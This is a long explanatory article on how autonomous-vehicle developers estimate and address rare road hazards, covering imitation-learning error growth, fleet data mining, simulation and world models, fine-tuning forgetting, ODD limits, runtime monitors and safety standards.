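chance that the next hazard is of a new kind ≈ N₁ ÷ N

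Both invented cities produce about 1,000 hazards in 10 million miles. In the city with 1,000 kinds, about 368 kinds will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 37%. In the city with 100,000 kinds, about 990 will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 99%. Both estimates match the table, although the calculation didn't use the number of kinds. Early in testing, the two cities produce hazards at the same rate per mile but differ in how often the hazards repeat.

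If a kind makes up a share p of all hazards, its chance of appearing exactly once in N observations is N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives p × (1 − p)^(N−1), which is also the chance that the kind is absent from N − 1 observations and appears in the next. The estimate works because adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next hazard is new.

This holds only if the observations are independent and come from the same mix of situations that the car will meet later. The developer also has to notice every hazard and sort them into sensible kinds. A developer that counts every closed lane as the same kind will soon stop finding new kinds, while one that treats every arrangement of cones as a separate kind will record almost every kind only once.

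Waymo's five recalls show how much the estimate depends on these choices. Waymo linked 38 events to the recalls: 12 involving school buses, 24 in freeway construction zones or closed lanes, one involving floodwater and one involving a police officer. Two of these four kinds appear once, so the estimate is 2 ÷ 38, or about 5%. But the events were not independent, since seven cars drove into the same kind of closure on one day. If each recall counts as one observation instead, three of the five are one-offs, and the estimate is 60%. Neither figure is usable, and the true value could lie between them or outside that range.

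Even a good estimate would cover only the chance of meeting a new situation, not how dangerous it would be. The unseen situations could be mostly harmless, or they could include the worst ones.

### Errors that a model brings on itself

Besides meeting hazards from outside the car, a model that copies human drivers can get itself into unfamiliar situations. For example, it can drift away from the centre of its lane and have no training examples of steering back.

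Suppose that a model makes T decisions on a trip, and that in situations like those in its training data it makes a mistake with probability ε each time. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, and every later decision is also wrong. A mistake at the start then costs T wrong decisions, one at the next step costs T − 1, and so on. For a small ε, the expected number of wrong decisions is about

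ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] ≈ εT² ÷ 2

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a model trained to imitate an expert has an expected extra error, compared with the expert, of at most εT². Here ε is the average probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters, and T is the number of steps in the trip. Doubling the length of the trip therefore quadruples this upper limit.

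For example, a model that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong makes 600 decisions in a minute. If it always recovered at once, it would average 0.006 wrong decisions per minute. If it never recovered, and every later decision was also wrong, it would average 1.8 in one minute and 7.2 in two. An open-loop test, which uses recorded human driving, would show an error rate of one in 100,000 in both cases.

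The bound describes the worst case. A car that drifts slightly usually gets another chance to correct itself, and the error then grows much more slowly.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy in 2011 called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on recordings of an expert.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
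4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the model and repeat.

The training data now include the model's own mistakes and how to recover from them, so the expected error can grow in proportion to T rather than T². If the model above learned to recover from any mistake within two seconds, it would average at most about 0.12 wrong decisions in one minute and 0.24 in two minutes.

This result depends on the model being able to learn the corrections and on its mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong decision puts the car under a truck, an expert's advice about the next decision cannot help. Letting a poor model drive is dangerous, so developers do much of this training in simulation or with a person ready to take over. People can also find it hard to give the right steering angle for a car they are not controlling.

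DAgger does little about the rare situations in Koopman's long tail, because the expert labels only what the model meets while driving. If the model never meets a closed lane, DAgger adds no examples of how to handle one.

### When one fix covers many situations

Koopman's calculation assumes that fixing one kind of hazard doesn't help with any other. This is its weakest assumption, because rare situations often have a lot in common. A driver who avoids a mattress on the road will probably also avoid a ladder or a dead deer.

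Suppose the 100,000 kinds in the invented city belong to 1,000 families of 100, and a fix for any member works for the whole family. Each family turns up once per 10 million miles, so the city is equivalent to the one with 1,000 kinds, and 100 million miles of driving is enough to find nearly everything. But if a shared fix works for only half of the kinds in each family, and the developer has to meet and fix the others one by one, the car still meets a hazard about every 22,000 miles after 100 million miles of driving. The argument therefore depends on how well a fix works in situations that the developer hasn't met.

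In simulated tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, models handled objects that only looked unfamiliar much better than situations that required unfamiliar behaviour. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) found that planners trained on ordinary driving did poorly in work zones, and that planners using hand-written rules did better but still failed to make the necessary lane changes.

Generalising across a group of related situations is most likely to work when the same cautious action is safe in all of them, and least likely when the situations look alike but require different actions, as with a person holding a stop sign and a person leaning on one.

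Koopman accepts that engineers can generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situation. He adds that a car also has to detect when it has met something unexpected, so that it can stay safe without knowing what it is. Suppose a car in the city with 100,000 kinds of hazard could detect 90% of new hazards and respond safely to 90% of those. It would handle 81% of them, and the distance between hazards it couldn't handle would rise from about 10,000 miles to 53,000. Fixing every hazard found in 10 million miles of driving would add only about 100 miles to the original 10,000.

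That calculation assumes a level of detection that would be hard to achieve, judging by existing models. Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have already conceded that their software can't handle every rare situation by itself, since they pay remote assistants to help when it gets stuck. But the software usually has to recognise that it needs help before an assistant can be useful.

### Harm as well as frequency

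Counting kinds of hazard gives the same weight to a car hesitating at an inflatable crocodile as to one hitting a child. Koopman and Widen note that the car industry's safety standards define risk as a combination of probability and severity. If most rare situations are harmless, a company can leave most of them unaddressed.

This lowers the total risk but doesn't make the dangerous situations easier to find by driving. If only 1% of the 100,000 kinds could kill someone, 99% of the deadly kinds would still be unseen after 10 million miles.

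A situation that occurs once per billion miles and kills one person each time adds 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Eleven such situations would together match the death rate for human drivers that RAND used. Yet a company that drove 275 million miles would have a 76% chance of never meeting any particular one of them.

Severity is more helpful if engineers can judge it before the event happens. They don't need a crash to know that moving a car with a person underneath is dangerous, or that children get out of school buses. They can consider the worst outcomes first and write rules to prevent them, however rare the circumstances.

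Developers can also reduce the harm from hazards they haven't thought of. Slowing from 40 mph to 25 mph removes about 61% of a car's kinetic energy, whatever it is about to hit. This is a good reason to start a service on slow streets. Slowing down doesn't reduce the danger in every case, because a slow or stopped car can be dangerous on a freeway.

### Simulated miles

A simulator can produce a closed lane or a child running into the road thousands of times a day, so developers don't have to wait for rare events. In his 2018 talk, Koopman objected that simulation "only tests things you have thought of", and he made the same objection to test tracks.

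The objection limits what simulated miles can achieve. Suppose a simulator includes the kinds that make up 60% of the hazards in the city with 100,000 kinds. If the simulation were perfectly realistic and the company fixed everything it found, the distance between hazards would rise from 10,000 miles to 25,000, far more than 100 million miles on the road would achieve. But the other 40% of hazards would remain, even after a billion more simulated miles. Realism also limits the benefit, because a fix may work on simulated cones but not on real ones.

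Simulation therefore works best for hazards that engineers already know about, including those that a software change might affect, such as stopped school buses.

Koopman's objection is a little too strong if a program chooses the tests. His talk also describes a tool that fed robots' software a mixture of normal and exceptional inputs, while a separate monitor checked whether the robot did anything unsafe. This kind of testing uncovered problems such as clocks that run backwards and lists too short for their contents. In one example, a joint angle of infinity made a robot swing its arm round dangerously. The engineers had to define unsafe behaviour, but they did not have to think of each combination of inputs that caused it. A similar search might have found the flaw in the Airbus filter, which appeared only when two ordinary spikes occurred with unlucky timing.

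Developers can also use situations that other drivers have recorded. Ghosh and colleagues turned dashcam videos into 4,244 scenes with layouts taken from real roads in 17 US cities. All of the scenes show work zones, though, because the researchers had chosen to study those.

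## Trials of remedies

A developer that knows its cars handle a situation badly can search its recordings for more examples, simulate the situation, retrain the model, keep the cars away from such situations, or add a component that detects trouble on the road. Hardly anyone has published a before-and-after test of such a remedy on a real car. Most available measurements come from simulators or from models answering questions about photographs.

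### Mining a fleet for rare clips

A fleet records far more video than a company can store or label, so the cars upload only clips selected by a small onboard program called a *trigger*. Some triggers are hand-written rules, such as one that saves a clip if the driver brakes hard while the software predicts a clear road. Others are small learned classifiers. *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* (codecompass00) describes a classifier that scores the camera footage, with the car uploading a clip if its score passes a threshold. People then review and label the clip and add it to the next training run.

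A false alarm in data mining takes a little of a reviewer's time, whereas the same mistake in a braking system could cause a crash. A company can therefore set a low threshold for mining and catch more of the events it is looking for.

According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running on its cars in 2021. Its engineers ran new models in "ghost mode", in which a model makes predictions without controlling the car, and used the results to adjust the triggers. The newsletter jokingly proposed a 222nd trigger, for a moving truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. Nobody would think to write that trigger without having seen or heard of such a truck.

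Engineers can also start from the model's failures. NVIDIA's *Power Features* describes this workflow:

1. Run a model on a broad set of clips and find the ones with the lowest scores.
2. Check whether these clips have something in common, such as a kind of weather or junction.
3. Search the existing recordings for more clips of the same kind, by description, by the paths of vehicles or by the objects present.
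4. Remove the wrong matches and label the rest.
5. Use the result as a difficult test, and to train a classifier that flags new examples as they arrive.

This can uncover a situation that nobody had written a trigger for, if the first set of clips contains an example and the scoring method gives the model a poor score on it. Searching is also getting easier. *SMc2f* (2026) uses descriptions in ordinary language to find scenes in a challenge with 1,000 15-second logs from six US cities. An engineer who hears about a new kind of accident can look for similar scenes without first writing a program.

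Each method finds only what its trigger or search describes. A trigger for cones would find many closed freeway lanes but would miss one blocked only by a patrol car. A trigger that compares the software's driving with a human driver's might find both kinds of closure, because the human would leave the lane and the software would not. But a driverless car has no human driver, and if it drives smoothly down an empty closed lane, its log may look like ordinary driving.

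There is much more public information about how companies find clips than about how much better their cars drive after training on them.

### Turning dashcam videos into driving tests

Drivers' own dashcams record many places that robotaxis never visit. Dash2Sim, the method that Ghosh and colleagues used to build their work-zone scenes, needs only a video from one forward-facing camera:

1. It retrieves Google Street View images taken nearby and matches them with the video to work out the camera's path at the correct scale.
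2. It finds vehicles, cones, barriers and signs in the video, follows them from frame to frame and estimates their positions in three dimensions.
3. It places everything on a public map in nuPlan, a driving simulator.
4. It replays the human driver's path in the simulator and keeps the scene for testing if the replay scores above 90 out of 100.

The last step is a replay check of the reconstruction, which 2,201 of the 4,244 scenes passed. None of the drivers had caused an accident, so a low score probably means that the program put an object in the wrong place or that the map is wrong. In a trial on another dataset, the shapes of the reconstructed paths were typically accurate to about 10 cm, but their positions on the map could be off by 3 to 9 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

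The check probably also removed some of the most useful scenes, because the simulator takes off points for hard braking and sharp steering, which a driver may need in an awkward work zone. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a correct scene can fail the check.

They tested five planners on the scenes that passed. The learned planners had trained on a million samples of ordinary driving. For the main score, a planner had to stay in the lanes near the human driver's route, which in a work zone often means following the channel marked by the cones. The last column shows the score when planners could use any lane on the map.

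| Planner | Type | Main score | Collision rate | Score with any lane allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 30.9 |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 57.4 |
| Pluto with a rule-based safety check | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% | 68.8 |

All five scored higher when any lane was acceptable, so part of their difficulty was changing lanes where the cones required it. Traffic was a smaller problem. Removing all moving road users raised PDM-Closed's score only from 53.0 to 56.4.

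The simulator gave every planner the exact positions of the cones, so perception errors caused none of these failures. A company that used mined images only to improve its cone detector would not fix them.

Ghosh and colleagues also retrained PlanTF on work-zone scenes, first from one city and eventually from all 17. Scenes from one city were enough to improve its score across all the cities. With all 17, its score roughly matched the Diffusion Planner's 24.0, and ten cities were enough for most of that gain. This is close to an ideal test of a data gap because only the training examples changed.

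Retraining modestly improved PlanTF's score, from 17.7 to about 24, on a test where a rule-based program scored 53. Before retraining, PlanTF had avoided most collisions by hardly moving, and much of the gain came from getting further along the route. A few thousand scenes may be too few to teach the necessary lane changes, or this network may be poorly suited to them.

All the videos show daytime driving in good weather. The simulated drivers follow simple rules and can't negotiate a merge or obey a worker with a flag. Ghosh and colleagues leave open whether a better score in these scenes predicts better driving on the road.

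### Waymo's world model and other generated scenes

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a generative model that can produce scenes no camera has recorded. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar readings for its own sensors.

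Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, moving other road users or making the simulated car drive differently. In simulators that only reconstruct a recording, the images break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route, which limits how differently it can drive. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

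Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in simulation and masters complex situations there before meeting them on public roads. The company's announcement includes examples such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. It includes no measurement of how closely the generated lidar matches a real sensor's readings, or how much better the software drives after training on generated scenes.

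The robotaxi that drove into floodwater in April had a fault that affected faster roads. Simulating a flood in a cul-de-sac would not have revealed it, so the incident doesn't show that the world model failed. The model can generate floods, but Waymo has not said whether it had simulated any on faster roads.

Smaller studies have measured how well remedies work. In *M4World* (2026), researchers used only a few real clips of an unusual truck that hauls trees to adapt a generative model, then generated many more clips of the truck in varied conditions. Adding these to a detector's training data substantially raised the share of such trucks it found, while its performance on ordinary objects stayed about the same. This method is useful for repairing a failure that engineers have already identified.

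*OpenLongTail* (2026) tests driving as well as detection. It uses a closed-loop simulator to compare versions of a driving model trained on recorded and synthetic clips of rare events. Two versions had average scores of 0.736 and 0.748, and neither collided in a work zone. Both collided in 5.6% of all runs, the rate that one collision in 18 runs would give. If each version had only 18 runs, differences between them may be due to luck.

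*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), a survey of research on such models, warns that realistic images don't guarantee safe driving. A generated video can look sharp while the vehicles in it behave impossibly. Small errors also accumulate in long simulations, until objects disappear or change shape. The survey cites one comparison in which driving models with similar errors on recorded data had success rates from 20% to 100% in interactive tests.

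The field has no agreed way to relate a simulator's realism to the number of crashes it helps prevent. Zeng and Dong propose three measures: the gap between a model's realism and its safety in interactive driving, the steadiness of its plans, and the amount of computing needed for each gain in safety. None of these would measure how many kinds of rare situation a simulator covers, so a company could report a million generated scenes without including one in which a patrol car closes a lane.

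A simulator can also search for failures automatically. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) describes programs that repeatedly change a scene to try to make the simulated car crash. Anthony Corso, who surveyed these programs, points out that some bizarre situation can always cause a crash in city traffic, so engineers also need to know which failures are likely. Only two of the nine available tools did more than look for any failure, however unlikely. Corso considered them insufficient for formally approving a whole vehicle. The search is also limited to conditions the simulator can vary.

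### What a model loses in retraining

Some developers start with a general model that has learned from images and text from the internet, and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on driving data. The general model may already recognise a rock or a police officer. But fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the network, and can damage abilities that aren't needed for the driving data. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

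Mao and colleagues used their 1,000 images of rare scenes to measure how much of a model's ability to name important objects remained after fine-tuning. They asked each model to name these objects, and a language model compared the answer with a checked list. A clearly mentioned object scored 1, a vague mention 0.5 and an omission 0. The share of the ability that a model kept is its average score after fine-tuning divided by its average before.

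RecogDrive-8B, a driving model trained on 13 datasets, scored 41.3, about three quarters of the 55.2 scored by the general model it was built from. In one example, it overlooked kerbs and rocks that the general model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path. A smaller model fine-tuned on a single driving dataset kept only 36% of its original ability. Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data reduce forgetting, which is plausible, though the two models also differ in size and design.

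They then fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, in several ways. *LoRA* leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Their own method, the Driving Expert Adapter, also leaves the original numbers unchanged, but it has several sets of additional numbers for different driving conditions and picks the most suitable sets for each scene.

| Version | Score on traffic questions | Score on rare objects | Share of rare-object ability kept |
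|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7 | 36.8 | |
| Full fine-tuning | 35.4 | 23.6 | 64.3% |
| LoRA | 22.3 | 23.8 | 64.6% |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 41.0 | 29.0 | 79.0% |

The adapter did best on traffic questions and caused the least forgetting, but it still made the model worse at naming rare objects. A developer who tested the model only on traffic questions would see an improvement from 28.7 to 41.0 and would not notice this decline.

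Part of that loss may be a change in how the models answer. If the driving data contain mostly short answers, a fine-tuned model may mention fewer objects even though it still recognises them. Asking the model directly whether there is a rock in the road would show whether it has forgotten how to recognise one or just leaves it out of its answers. The main scores also don't measure driving, so they can't show how many more crashes the forgetting would cause.

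One published example shows a construction zone at a junction at night. ImpromptuVLA, a fully fine-tuned model, reported no obstacles, while the model with the adapter identified the construction zone. This is a single picture chosen by the adapter's inventors, but it shows why a company should repeat its old tests on rare scenes after each round of training.

### Restricting where and how fast the system is used

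A company can avoid a situation its software handles badly by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its cars are meant to drive themselves, for example by keeping them off freeways. The change can take effect the same day and requires no new training data, but the company loses business and collects fewer recordings of the difficult situation.

A restriction has to cover every place where the fault could appear. Waymo first suspended freeway driving only in Phoenix, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, so the suspension could not prevent similar mistakes later in the San Francisco Bay Area.

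Staged release limits the harm from unknown faults. In spring 2026, Waymo's fleet drove 10 million miles every 18 days. If a company with a fleet that busy installed an update on 5% of its cars for two weeks, those cars would drive about 390,000 miles. If the update caused a dangerous mistake once per 100,000 miles, the company could expect about four mistakes, instead of 78 with the whole fleet, and would have only a 2% chance of seeing none.

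If an update causes a mistake once per 10 million miles, the trial has a 96% chance of showing no such mistakes, so the company would probably install the faulty update everywhere. The trial also has to take place when and where the situation occurs. Cars that test an update only during the summer holidays would meet hardly any school buses.

### Why a monitor can miss that the car has left its limits

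In principle, a runtime monitor could detect that a car has left its ODD and make it stop or hand over control. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why this is easier for some systems than for others. A drone that must stay inside a set area can check its position with ordinary navigation equipment, and a conventional guidance program can turn it back at the boundary. Neither the equipment nor the program depends on the learned software it supervises.

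A car can check its speed and location in the same way. But to check whether a planned path is safe, the monitor needs the positions of other vehicles, people and cones, which it usually gets from learned perception software. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

An ODD that excludes closed lanes is hard to enforce because the car must recognise that a lane is closed, which may be what its software fails to do. The DLR drone's monitor worked well because it checked height, speed and camera angle, which the drone could measure without interpreting the camera image.

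One alternative is a simple, separate system that only brakes for obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a possible compromise, but point out that forward collisions are only one kind of hazard and that braking is not always the right response. The main software also has to allow for the separate system, or a safe manoeuvre that passes close to another car could trigger an emergency stop.

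A system that judges safety by distance may not brake in a closed lane. A car that has driven between two cones can have hundreds of metres of empty road ahead, so its path looks safe by every measure of distance until it reaches the workers.

A company can also use its monitors to look for warning signs across its fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep at least one metre away from pedestrians. If the fleet often comes closer than that, something is wrong even if nobody has been hurt. For road works, the company might count how often cars cross a line of cones. But if the software doesn't recognise the cones, the count stays at zero, so the company also needs reports from passengers, police and road crews.

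### What the standards require

Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. According to Patel and colleagues' summary, developers can address a known scenario by changing what the system does, improving or adding sensors, or adding a fail-safe such as emergency braking. They look for unknown scenarios by testing the software, hardware and whole vehicle in varied conditions.

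ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like a component of the car, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. A developer following it should be able to explain why the data suit the ODD and what happens to them when the ODD changes.

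UL 4600 covers self-driving vehicles and requires the developer to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't set a number of test miles. It has extensive requirements for warning measures like the one-metre rule, so that experience on the road can expose a weak part of the argument. Of the three documents, it is the most explicit about what to do about situations the developer did not expect.

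An assessor can check that a company searched for hazards, recorded what it found and acted on it, but can't check that it found every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing alone can't provide very high confidence, and that engineers don't understand how learned components work well enough to supply the remaining confidence. They recommend several layers of protection instead, but accept that some layers will also depend on learned perception.

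Listing a hazard does not mean that the car can handle it. Waymo's search rules included construction zones in October 2025.

### A closed freeway lane at night

Suppose a road crew closes the right lane of a freeway at 11 p.m. with a diagonal row of cones. The lane is empty for 500 metres beyond the cones, and then people are working in it. A robotaxi approaches in that lane at 65 mph.

| Remedy | How it could help | How it could fail | Best measured result |
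|---|---|---|---|
| Mining the fleet | Supplies real images of cones at night | Misses closures that the trigger doesn't describe | No public before-and-after driving test |
| Dashcam scenes | Let a planner practise leaving the lane | Contain no night driving and don't test detection | One planner's score rose from 17.7 to about 24 |
| Generated scenes | Show any layout in any light | Cones may not reflect headlights as real ones do | Better detection of one unusual truck |
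| Fine-tuning with an adapter | Teaches driving with less damage to older abilities | Still loses some recognition of rare objects | One model kept 79% of its score |
| Keeping off freeways | Removes the danger at once | Protects only where and while it applies | No controlled comparison |
| Obstacle monitor | Brakes for workers or cones in the path | Finds nothing wrong with an empty closed lane | No public test in closed lanes |

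The car has to recognise the closure and then leave the lane, and the right remedy depends on which step fails. In an invented example, a car recognises 90% of closures and responds correctly to 60% of those, so it handles 54% overall. Raising recognition to 99% would increase the total to only 59%, while raising correct responses to 95% would increase it to 86%. The planners in Dash2Sim drove badly even though they were given the position of every cone, so more pictures of cones may not be the best remedy.

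Staying off freeways is the only remedy in the table that doesn't depend on the software interpreting the scene correctly. It is the obvious choice while people are at risk, but it doesn't improve the software. The company could also get the times and places of planned closures from the road authority and route its cars around them, but that would not help with a lane the police had closed five minutes earlier.

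Waymo's June 2026 update for construction zones combined several changes, but its cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. Because the company has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove before and after the update, outsiders can't tell whether it prevented most of these mistakes or almost none.

Engineers could get a better answer on a test track for little money. They could set out the same cones at night and drive a car past them 50 times with the old software and 50 times with the new. They could then replace the cones with a parked patrol car to see whether the fix also works for a closure it was not designed for.
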